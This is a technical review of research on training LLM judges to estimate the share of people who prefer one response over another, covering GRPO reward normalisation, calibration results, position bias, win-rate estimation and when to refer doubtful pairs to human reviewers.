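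### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to skip the division, which two earlier forecasting projects did, according to Ye and colleagues. RLOO also works and, unlike PPO, doesn't require training a second model to predict rewards. A developer who wants advantages of a convenient size can divide every reward in the training run by the same constant, which leaves the balance between labels intact.

Collecting several votes per pair would also help, if the reward scores each report against the vote share. When reports are clustered, the division then steers the judge towards the median vote share instead of the mean. The median of single votes is 0 or 1, whereas the median of ten-vote shares from a 70–30 population is 0.7. But this gives up the advantage of needing only one label per pair.

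At least one team has trained a preference judge with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scores two responses and also ranks them. The judge earns reward for naming the right winner and for giving scores close to the labelled ones. In 78 per cent of groups, all the outputs named the same winner, so their rewards could differ only in the score term. The paper omits the division because it would have inflated these small differences. The paper calls the score term "calibration", but it measures distance from labelled scores, not from the share of people who prefer a response. The paper also reports no comparison with a version that kept the division, so its choice isn't evidence that the division harms judges.

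### Are Li and colleagues' judges affected?

Li and colleagues don't specify how they compute the "advantage estimate" in their GRPO objective. They cite Shao and colleagues, whose version includes the division. If they used that version, the theory predicts that their judges overstate majorities.

They print complete outputs for four pairs from their main test set. The targets in the table are shares of ten simulated votes:

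| Model and question | Estimated target | Untrained, with reasons | Fine-tuned on vote shares, with reasons | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, a haiku about spring | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, a text about polytopes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, "What is an anemone?" | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, a rash on the neck | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

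The division would produce reports like 0.98 and 0.99 for targets of 0.90 and 0.70, but these reports are weak evidence for it. On the anemone question, the untrained model already gave 0.95, and supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use GRPO, gave 0.90. On the polytope text, the judge trained with the log reward was too cautious. The targets are also uncertain, since each rests on only ten votes. Four examples chosen for illustration can't show which of these explanations is right.

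There are also reasons to expect less drift than in the gene experiment. Li and colleagues trained for one pass over the data, compared with Bereket and Leskovec's sixteen. Li and colleagues also weighted the penalty for moving away from the original model at 0.01 instead of 0.001. The drift is slowest on the most contested pairs, because the expected advantage of a higher report is proportional to 2*p*\* − 1, which is 0.1 for a 55–45 split and 0.8 for a 90–10 split.

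Their published calibration scores can't settle the question, because they use majority labels, and overconfident reports score well against those. The ten-vote shares could provide a first check. If people prefer B in only 80 per cent of votes on the pairs where a judge reports about 0.95, the judge is overconfident. Testing whether the division causes this would require training the same judge on the same single votes, once with the division and once without, and comparing the squared errors against the vote shares.

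*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* has the closest published comparison on opinion data. It trained models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions, and found little difference between GRPO with and without the division. With groups of two, the error was 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it, and with groups of four it was 0.207 and 0.181. However, the paper studies rewards that depend on the other outputs in the group, and GRPO has problems with those rewards even without the division. The results are therefore weak evidence about a judge that receives a proper score on single votes.

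### Does training for reasoning make this worse?

Many recent models have already been through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers before anyone trains them as judges. In tests by Ni and colleagues, models trained this way did worse on the most divisive examples. Forcing the models to reason for longer did not improve their predictions, though it could have let them consider more points of view.

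This result doesn't test the division in GRPO, because a reward for correct answers favours extreme reports even if the algorithm follows its gradient perfectly. It does matter for the choice of starting model. If a reasoning model writes almost the same extreme number in every output, GRPO has few differences to learn from, with or without the division. Li and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, which may have avoided this problem.

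A proper reward applied without the division can correct a judge's probability without improving its reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their calibrated models don't necessarily reason rigorously about uncertainty in their chains of thought. Among Li and colleagues' examples in the table above, the eight outputs from judges trained by reinforcement learning discuss only the merits of the two responses. None considers how many people might disagree, even though the reward scores that quantity.

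## What have experiments with trained judges found?

Li and colleagues trained two small models as judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and gave each training method 50,000 simulated votes. Supervised fine-tuning used ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning used one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. The prompts came from JudgeLM's data, with responses by 11 open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. The researchers set aside another 1,000 pairs, with ten votes each, for testing.

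| Judge | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.1255 | 77.7% | 0.1183 | 0.1823 | 67.2% | 0.1846 |
| Untrained, stated after reasons | 0.1065 | 78.9% | 0.0869 | 0.1571 | 72.4% | 0.1693 |
| Untrained, share of 30 verdicts | 0.1217 | 79.2% | 0.1374 | 0.1840 | 72.5% | 0.2075 |
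| Untrained, verdict-token probability | 0.1162 | 80.7% | 0.1285 | 0.1775 | 73.8% | 0.2102 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.7% | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 74.0% | 0.1529 |
| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 82.6% | 0.1341 |
| Fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares | 0.1033 | 82.1% | 0.1111 | 0.1033 | 81.2% | 0.1095 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 0.1141 | 0.1192 | 82.4% | 0.1472 |
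| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 85.8% | 0.1015 |

Squared error measures the distance from the ten-vote share, and agreement is the fraction of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the majority label. The ECE figures also use majority labels, so a judge can score worse for reporting the true split.

The Brier reward gives both models their lowest squared error and highest agreement, but these judges are still often far from the vote share. Gemma's squared error of 0.0764 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.28, or 0.23 after subtracting the most that noise in the votes could contribute. The corresponding figures for Qwen are 0.30 and 0.25.

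### The claims and the tables

The trained judges consistently outperform the baselines on agreement but not on the other measures, although Li and colleagues write that they do so on all metrics. On Gemma, temperature scaling beats three of the four trained judges on squared error and all four on ECE. Asking the untrained model for reasons before its probability also gives a slightly lower ECE than training with the Brier reward. On Qwen, temperature scaling narrowly beats the log reward on squared error.

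The ECE difference between temperature scaling and the Brier reward on Gemma is only 0.005, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 pairs. The squared errors are better evidence, and they favour the Brier reward but not training in general.

The paper's introduction reports an 18 to 51 per cent reduction in squared error, a 4 to 45 per cent reduction in ECE and a 7 to 81 per cent gain in consistency when the responses swap places. All six figures match comparisons with one of the weakest baselines, the untrained model that states a probability without reasons. Compared with temperature scaling, the Brier reward lowers squared error by 9 per cent on Gemma and 24 per cent on Qwen. It raises ECE by 6 per cent on Gemma but lowers it by 34 per cent on Qwen.

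The Brier reward did better than the log reward on every measure in the table. Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties for confident errors make training unstable, but they report no test of this. In supervised fine-tuning, written reasons increased the squared error for Gemma and reduced it for Qwen.

### How much of the gain comes from lower confidence?

Temperature scaling leaves the model's verdicts essentially unchanged, so it shows how much improvement can be achieved just by making the model less confident. On Gemma, the Brier-reward judge's squared error is 0.040 lower than that of the raw verdict-token probabilities, and temperature scaling alone achieves 81 per cent of that reduction. On Qwen, it achieves 68 per cent.

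Training also improves the choice of winner, which temperature scaling can't do. Compared with the verdict-token read-out, agreement rises by 6 percentage points on Gemma and 12 on Qwen. But this improvement may have little to do with learning probabilities, because the judges were trained on Gemini's votes and tested against other Gemini votes. Training a discrete judge on the same labels would probably also have brought its verdicts closer to Gemini's.

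Li and colleagues didn't train such a judge, so their comparison can't separate the effect of matching a distribution from the effect of learning the teacher's preferences. A useful control would be to train the same models to name the winner on the same 50,000 votes, then apply temperature scaling. Another would be to train them with ordinary cross-entropy on the verdict token, which has the right optimum with one vote per comparison and takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

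The untrained baselines' results may also depend on their prompts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) changed only the output format, from a small structured record to a single token, and found that the judge gave the same answer in both formats on 47.2 per cent of 500 items. Li and colleagues used one prompt for each read-out, so some of the differences between their baselines may come from wording and format.

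### Few test pairs divide the simulated voters

The paper doesn't say how many of the 1,000 test pairs are contested, but its F1 scores contain a clue. F1 combines two measures for each label: how often the judge is right when it chooses that label, and how many of the label's true cases it finds. Li and colleagues average F1 over three labels, A, B and tie. A judge that never reports a tie scores zero on the third label. If *a* is its agreement, *t* is the fraction of tied pairs, and it does about equally well on A and B, then

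$$F_1 \approx \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2a}{2-t}.$$

With *t* = 0.03, this formula gives 0.580, the reported score, for the Brier-reward version of Qwen. It also closely fits the scores of six of the other seven trained judges. So about 3 per cent of the test pairs appear to have split five to five, compared with the 9 per cent expected if the targets were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulated voters must therefore have mostly agreed.

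The exception is Qwen fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares, which has the highest F1 in the comparison, 0.6075. The formula gives 0.55, so this judge must have labelled some of the ties correctly, which none of the others seems to have done. However, it has the lowest agreement of the four trained Qwen judges.

Average results are less informative when the test set has few contested pairs. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond correlation*, warn that a single aggregate score can hide important differences between human and machine labels. According to Li and colleagues, that paper proposes grouping the data by how uncertain the human labels are. Li and colleagues don't group their own results this way, so their results don't show whether training helped on the contested pairs or mainly on the easy ones.

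They also omit the simplest baseline, a judge that always reports 0.5. If the vote shares were spread evenly, that judge would have a squared error of 0.10. The real figure is probably higher because the votes are more lopsided. The Brier-reward judges have errors below 0.10 on both models, but the untrained Qwen's stated probabilities have an error of 0.18, which may be no better than always reporting 0.5.

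### Position bias

The training data for all the trained judges included every pair in both orders. To test the effect, Li and colleagues ran the judges on both orders of each test pair and measured their consistency and average absolute symmetry deviation.

| Judge | Gemma: consistency | Gemma: deviation | Qwen: consistency | Qwen: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 73.0% | 0.224 | 49.6% | 0.346 |
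| Untrained, stated after reasons | 80.9% | 0.171 | 64.0% | 0.312 |
| Temperature scaling | 79.6% | 0.124 | 64.9% | 0.195 |
| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 83.8% | 0.188 | 82.8% | 0.183 |
| Fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares | 78.0% | 0.229 | 83.4% | 0.165 |
| Log reward | 87.8% | 0.123 | 87.3% | 0.126 |
| Brier reward | 89.3% | 0.103 | 90.1% | 0.096 |

When Qwen stated a probability directly without training, swapping the order of the two responses changed its winner on half the pairs, and it usually favoured the second response. Training with the Brier reward reduced the changes to one pair in ten. That is a large improvement, but the paper's description of a deviation of 0.096 as near-perfect is an overstatement. If a judge with that deviation gives response B a probability of 0.70 in one order, it gives B about 0.60 or 0.80 in the other.

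Training didn't always help. Gemma fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares was less consistent and had a larger deviation than the untrained Gemma that wrote reasons.

These results also don't show that matching a distribution caused the reduction in position bias, because the judge was trained on both orders of each pair, with opposite labels. That data directly teaches a judge that position shouldn't matter, and a discrete judge could learn from it too. Li and colleagues don't report a version trained without the swapped copies.

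### Many pairs or many votes?

Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, reinforcement learning on many single votes is more efficient than supervised fine-tuning on fewer vote shares. The results with the Brier reward support this for both models. But with the log reward and the same 50,000 single votes, the Qwen judge had a higher squared error than either of its supervised counterparts.

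The two approaches differ in more than the number of pairs. Supervised training imitates text, while reinforcement learning rewards a score. They also use very different amounts of computation. If both datasets doubled in size when the researchers added the swapped copies, three passes of supervised training used 30,000 example texts, while one pass of reinforcement learning generated 3.2 million outputs.

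One control partly separates these factors. The researchers also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs that had ten votes each. This judge had better agreement and ECE than the untrained model but did worse than the one trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Since both used the same algorithm and reward, the result supports the researchers' explanation that a greater variety of pairs helps. However, they plot the result without giving numbers, and they tested only Qwen. If they made one pass over each dataset, the judge with fewer pairs also had a tenth as many updates, which could also explain why it did worse.

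The best way to divide votes among items is different for testing than for training. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation based on five datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. The researchers simulated two models, made one worse by a known amount, and checked which ways of dividing the votes reliably revealed the difference. Tests against majority votes worked best with many items and few raters per item, while tests of the full range of opinion needed fewer items and generally more than ten raters per item. So Li and colleagues were right to collect repeated votes for their test set, even though they didn't need them for reinforcement learning.

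### Transfer to human labels

The results described so far all concern simulated voters. Li and colleagues also tested their judges, without further training, on PandaLM's 1,000 test pairs, each labelled by three people. They scored the judges against the majority vote and took the scores of rival systems from the 2023 JudgeLM paper.

| Judge | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as reported in 2023 | 66.5% | 0.618 |
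| JudgeLM-7B, as reported in 2023 | 65.1% | 0.619 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on vote shares | 68.6% | 0.500 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares | 72.5% | 0.627 |
| Gemma, Brier reward | 73.2% | 0.622 |
| Gemma, log reward | 73.6% | 0.518 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on vote shares | 70.3% | 0.495 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares | 71.9% | 0.642 |
| Qwen, Brier reward | 73.0% | 0.556 |
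| Qwen, log reward | 71.6% | 0.536 |

All eight judges agree with the human majority more often than the 2023 version of GPT-4 did, but only three have a higher F1. Ties are probably the reason again, because a judge that rarely outputs exactly 0.5 rarely predicts one.

This is weak evidence that training on simulated votes transfers to people. The table omits the untrained Gemma and Qwen, so it doesn't show whether training improved their agreement with human labels. PandaLM also excludes the pairs on which annotators disagreed significantly, which leaves little disagreement for a judge to predict. Li and colleagues report no squared error against the three votes.

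In one example from this test, the task was to correct the grammar of a short message about finishing a marathon. The two responses differ only in that B has "had told" where A has "told" and "impact" where A has "effect". The human label favours B. The untrained Gemma and the version fine-tuned on reasons and vote shares both gave B 0.60, while the Brier-reward version gave it 0.98. The 0.98 scores best against the majority label, but nobody knows whether 98 per cent of people would choose B, because the label records only which response the majority preferred.

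The paper also presents its supervised judges as highly data-efficient because JudgeLM-7B learned from 20 times as many examples. But each of the paper's 5,000 pairs had ten votes, so JudgeLM-7B had only twice as many labels, 100,000 compared with 50,000.

A judge's agreement with a human majority also depends on which people voted. *Whose Gold?* compared three LLM judges with expert and crowd majorities on the MultiPref preference dataset. Of the items on which a judge matched one of the two majorities, it matched the crowd's on 54 to 58 per cent.

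### Questions with a correct answer

A judge trained to predict opinion might become worse at recognising facts. Li and colleagues tested for this on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is verifiably correct. They ran each pair in both orders and combined the two verdicts. When trained with the Brier reward, Gemma scored 46.6 per cent and Qwen 44.9 per cent.

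They conclude that training on preference distributions doesn't reduce accuracy on objective tasks. But this table also leaves out the two untrained models, so the scores could represent a gain, a loss or no change. It instead compares the trained judges with other systems, mostly from 2024. Gemma's overall score is 2 percentage points above Gemini-1.5-pro's, a difference of seven pairs out of 350, which is well within chance. GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent and Skywork-Critic-8B, a judge trained on a larger dataset, scored 53.4 per cent. These results don't show how the trained judges compare with models available in 2026.

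### Judges trained on human votes

Chen and colleagues ran the control missing from Li's experiments, training the same models either on the distribution of human labels or on the most frequent label alone. They used SNLI and MNLI, two inference datasets with five annotators per item; SummEval, with 5,104 sets of 1-to-5 ratings of summaries; and MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons from Zheng's group. They trained on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the human one.

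| Model and training | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench | MT-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.16 | 2.82 | 2.48 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most frequent label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distribution | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most frequent label | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 61.4% |
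| Llama-3.1-8B, distribution | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 63.6% |

The MNLI results are the clearest evidence that the training target matters. Training Llama on the most frequent label raised its accuracy from 70.5 to 89.2 per cent but hardly changed the divergence. Training on the distribution reached the same accuracy and cut the divergence by more than half.

MT-Bench is the only one of the four datasets in which people choose between two responses, and its evidence is weaker. A model that gave equal probability to A, B and a tie would have a divergence of at most ln 3, or 1.10. All the untrained models have a higher divergence because they put almost all their probability on one answer. The divergence penalises this so heavily that much of the gain from training could come simply from the models becoming less confident. Chen and colleagues didn't include temperature scaling, which would have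 shown how much of it did.

On this dataset, the advantage over training on the most frequent label also comes almost entirely from perturbing the votes during training. The divergence for Qwen was 0.675 with perturbation and 0.831 without it, compared with 0.833 for training on the most frequent label. This makes sense if most pairs have one vote, because the two training targets are then identical. It is less clear why perturbation helps. Perturbation moves labels away from the model's output, but a single vote is already at the end of the scale and cannot move any further. The gain must come from pairs with several votes or from details of the implementation.

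GPT-4o remained better at picking the most frequent human choice on MT-Bench, by about 5 percentage points. The preprint's abstract claims improved accuracy, but the published abstract of Chen and colleagues calls the accuracy competitive.

Newer methods also learn from individual human ratings. Lyu and colleagues' steering method raised a judge's average rank correlation with aggregate human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. They compared it with NAPHA, a correction that Steindl and colleagues proposed in 2026 to match human label distributions. On the code preferences in HelpSteer3, steering came closer to the human distributions, with a distance of 0.546 against 0.582 for the better version of NAPHA.

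*LLMAdBench* (2026) trained a judge, a version of Qwen3-8B, on people's preferences between chatbot responses that contain advertising. The judge predicted held-out human labels better than a majority vote of eight untrained judges, which was right only about half the time when ties counted as a third answer. However, the judge was trained on individual labels rather than vote shares and tested for accuracy, so the result doesn't show that it can predict how people's votes split.

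Some evidence also suggests that a trained judge can use a more realistic range of scores and still assign them to the wrong responses. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats each set of ratings as a direction and measures its angle to human ratings, where 90 degrees means no relation. In one comparison, untrained judges were 84 to 89 degrees from a pair of human raters, while another person was 74 to 78 degrees from the same pair. Training reliably widened the judges' range of scores but did not reliably reduce the angle.

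### Can untrained models tell where people disagree?

Untrained models seem to predict poorly how people divide, so a developer probably needs more than a good prompt. The most direct evidence is the weak correlation that Ni and colleagues found between predicted and observed disagreement on HelpSteer2 preferences. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar gap for emotions, where models can identify the emotion that people name but do not reproduce how uncertain people are about it.

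Other recent studies are more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models questions about court opinions and let them answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people had also answered each question, and the less they agreed, the less certain the models were. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that human coders also disagreed about.

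These findings contradict Ni's less directly than they seem to. Ranking items by how contested they are is easier than estimating the proportions for each one. If several models disagree about a text, a developer can suspect that people will too, without knowing whether they will split 55 to 45 or 80 to 20. The tasks also differ, since coding a text or a court opinion usually involves written guidelines, while choosing between two chatbot responses is more a matter of taste.

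*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests one reason why it is hard to predict what proportion of people will prefer each response. On 21 selected pairs, seven people agreed about the overall winner only 57.6 per cent of the time, but about which response was better in particular respects 92.8 per cent of the time. They seem to have seen the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. A model could therefore describe both responses accurately and still mispredict the proportions, because these depend on how many people care more about one quality than another.

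Average agreement across criteria can be misleading, though. When two LLM judges in that study chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5 per cent of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time. Some of their disagreement was therefore about facts rather than priorities.

Single human votes make such explanations hard to check. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three inexpensive judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 per cent of 2,351 comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 per cent. The judges may share a bias, or the one person who voted may have had an unusual opinion. When whole systems were compared by averaging over many votes, the judges shared a wrong conclusion in only one of 23 comparisons. This suggests that unusual votes explain a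 good part of the pattern.

### Tests of newer models

Li and colleagues trained models from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges, including frontier models from April 2026, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They used about 541,000 judgements to measure agreement, consistency and bias. Correcting for chance lowered agreement on MT-Bench by 33 to 41 percentage points. A judge's rank differed by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a high score on one is a poor guide to the others. The study did not test whether the judges could predict vote shares.

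*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on whether a persuasive text would change someone's belief. GPT-5.5 did best, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.178 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the models agreed with one another much more than with people. Despite this low agreement, the models might still have estimated the proportion of people persuaded well, because the test compares yes-or-no answers with human labels. If 60 per cent of people changed their minds about every text, the best verdict would always be "yes", and its chance-corrected agreement would be zero.

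None of these studies had a 2026 frontier model estimate what share of people would prefer a response and then checked the estimate against repeated human votes. More capable models won't necessarily do better. In Chen and colleagues' results, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B was closer to the human distribution than GPT-4o on three of the four datasets, although it was less accurate on all four. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that capability and closeness to human distributions go together, citing GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4o-mini and the untrained Qwen.

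## When do better probabilities lead to better decisions?

Even the best trained judges in these experiments are typically off from the simulated population's true split by more than 20 percentage points. How much this matters depends on the decision. An estimate of a model's win rate can be accurate despite large individual errors if they cancel out, while a choice between two responses depends only on whether the judge's probability is above or below one half.

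### Win rates

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons with another model in which people prefer its response. Suppose the target probability that people prefer model B's response is 0.6 on every prompt. As in the earlier example of a 52–48 split, counting a perfect judge's verdicts gives B a win rate of 100 per cent, while averaging the judge's probabilities gives 60 per cent.

The average can be right even if the judge is wrong on every prompt. A judge that reports 0.4 on half the prompts and 0.8 on the other half also arrives at 60 per cent. All the estimate needs is for the judge's errors on this comparison to average zero:

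$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)-p^*(x)\right]=0.$$

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports a milder form of the same distortion in Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Eight judges each scored the responses in about 25,000 comparisons between 55 models that people had also voted on. When each comparison was reduced to a win, loss or tie, the judges ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But the ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge, because strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low.

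They then replaced each verdict with a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*s*)), where *s* is the difference between the two responses' scores and β is a fitted number. The average error on models left out of the fitting was 17.9 points. For two equally good models, an error of that size in their rating gap would change the predicted win rate from 50 to 52.6 per cent, while an error of 63.4 points would change it to 59 per cent. The correction gives the same probability to all pairs with the same score difference, but computing ratings doesn't require telling those pairs apart.

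Li and colleagues tested win rates on a single comparison, between Gemma 1.0 and Gemma 1.1, using 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used judges built on Qwen because a judge built on Gemma might favour Gemma models. Gemma 1.0 won 43.4 per cent of the human votes. The paper's six estimates of that figure range from 30.8 to 74.0 per cent, and two of them wrongly put Gemma 1.0 ahead. The researchers report that the fine-tuned judges came closer to the human figure.

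The closest estimate, 36.6 per cent, is 6.8 points below the human figure. If each prompt had one vote, the human figure has a standard error of less than 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The estimate implies an Elo lead of 95 points for Gemma 1.1, while the human figure implies 46. A judge that always reported 0.5 would have missed by 6.6 points, less than any of the six estimates, but it wouldn't have shown which model was better. Results from one pair of models are not enough to rank the methods.

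Good calibration on a mixture of models doesn't prevent such errors, because it only makes them cancel over the whole mixture. For example, the earlier judge that gives 0.7 to the longer response may be calibrated across many models. Suppose a new model pads its answers so they are always longer than its rival's, but people prefer them only half the time. The judge estimates its win rate at 70 per cent instead of 50. The developer needs the errors to cancel within this comparison, which is a case of the calibration within groups discussed earlier.

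### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A small sample of human labels from the comparison in question can reveal the bias and remove it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, proposed Bayesian corrections for this purpose. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a simpler formula from medical screening, for judges that mark single responses as correct or incorrect. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct response and *q*₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a share θ of the responses is correct, the judge accepts on average a share

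$$\mathbb{E}[\hat a]=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

and solving for θ gives the corrected estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat a+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

A judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7 accepts 90 per cent of correct responses and rejects 70 per cent of incorrect ones. If it accepts half of all responses, that implies only a third are correct. The share it accepts is higher than the true share of correct responses, θ, when θ is below 0.75, and lower when θ is above 0.75. The developer estimates *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a sample of responses labelled by people. If a judge with these rates accepts 30 per cent of responses, about 200 labels, split equally between correct and incorrect responses, give a confidence interval for θ narrower than 0.1.

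The formula assumes that people agree, or that some rule settles their disagreements, so it is hard to apply to preferences. In the comparison where every target is 0.6 and the verdict is always "B", the judge names B both when a voter prefers B and when a voter prefers A, so *q*₁ is 1, *q*₀ is 0, and the denominator is zero.

Prediction-powered inference, one of the alternatives that Lee and colleagues discuss, still works here. In its simplest form, the judge assesses all *N* pairs, people cast one vote on each of *n* pairs chosen at random, and the developer adds the judge's average error on the sample to its overall average:

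$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-p(x_j)\right).$$

This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. A better judge makes it more precise, since for large *N* its variance is about

$$\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}\left[p^*(1-p^*)\right]+\mathrm{Var}(p^*-p)\right).$$

If half the pairs have a target of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a perfect judge reduces the votes needed for a standard error of 2 percentage points from 625 to 225. If every target is 0.6, even a perfect judge doesn't reduce the number of votes, because the targets don't vary between pairs. Once human labels have removed the bias, the judge is therefore useful to the extent that it predicts how targets differ between pairs.

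Lee and colleagues object that this kind of method becomes biased if the labelled sample differs from the rest of the data, whereas their formula doesn't. But their formula avoids this bias only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, which is doubtful for preferences. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 90 per cent of voters when the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, but with only 60 per cent when they are 0.6 and 0.4. Error rates measured by comparing a strong model with a weak one are therefore wrong for two similar models.

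### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* responses to one prompt, and a judge picks the one to keep. With two responses, the choice depends only on whether the judge's probability is above or below one half. Temperature scaling never moves a probability across one half, so it can't change the choice, and its large improvement in squared error on Gemma wouldn't help here.

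Landesberg tested how well an LLM judge selects the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three responses came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from the larger Llama-405B. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and the program kept the highest-scoring response, breaking ties at random. Landesberg then used reference scores released with the data to measure how good the choice was. The main measure, recovery, is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves.

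| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with reference scores, all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Best response chosen | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The first correlation looks fairly high because differences between prompts account for 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 per cent in the judge's. All the responses to an easy prompt may be good, and a judge that scores them all highly can raise the overall correlation without identifying which response is best. In the extreme case, a judge that gave every response its prompt's average reference score would be perfectly calibrated and have a correlation of 0.9 with the reference scores, but its recovery would be zero.

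Ties were a further problem. Two thirds of the pairs of responses had equal scores, and on 99 per cent of prompts the top response tied with at least one other. Landesberg therefore also asked GPT-5 to compare responses directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Both recovery figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

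GPT-5 had given equal scores to both items in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When asked to compare the items directly, it chose one in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3 per cent for small differences in reference score to 94.1 per cent for large ones. Direct comparison evidently revealed differences that were missing from GPT-5's separate scores.

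This favours pairwise judges, but comparing every pair among four responses takes six runs, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders, whereas scoring each response takes four. Landesberg found that the gains did not hold in all of the stricter best-of-four tests with a limited budget. The reference is a single released score per response, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would have preferred the chosen responses.

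With three or more responses, the size of the probabilities can matter again. Suppose a judge reports these probabilities for three responses to one prompt:

| Comparison | Probability that the first is preferred |
|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 |
| A against C | 0.60 |
| B against C | 0.95 |

A wins both of its comparisons, so a developer who counts verdicts picks A. A developer who adds up the probabilities picks B, because B's total is 1.35 and A's is 1.20. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the probabilities also ranks B first.

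If 95 per cent of people really prefer B to C, B has the higher average share of votes. If the true figure is 70 per cent, B's total falls to 1.10, and A is the right choice whether we add up the probabilities or discard their size. Qian and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why discarding the size of a judge's probabilities sometimes improves a ranking. Both methods give the same order when the probabilities all fit one set of scores, but when the probabilities contradict each other, one exaggerated probability can outweigh several modest ones. Calibration therefore helps selection when a developer has to add up probabilities from different comparisons.

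### Referring doubtful pairs to people

A developer can also let the judge decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose a wrong decision costs $10 and a human review costs $2. If the judge gives B a probability of *p*, choosing the more probable response has an expected cost of 10 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) dollars. This exceeds the cost of a review when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the developer should send those pairs to a person.

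The two kinds of error may have different costs. Suppose wrongly choosing B costs $20, perhaps because B could be unsafe, and wrongly choosing A costs $5. The developer should then choose A when 5*p* is at most 2, so when *p* is at most 0.4, and B when 20(1 − *p*) is at most 2, so when *p* is at least 0.9. Cases with *p* between 0.4 and 0.9 go to a reviewer.

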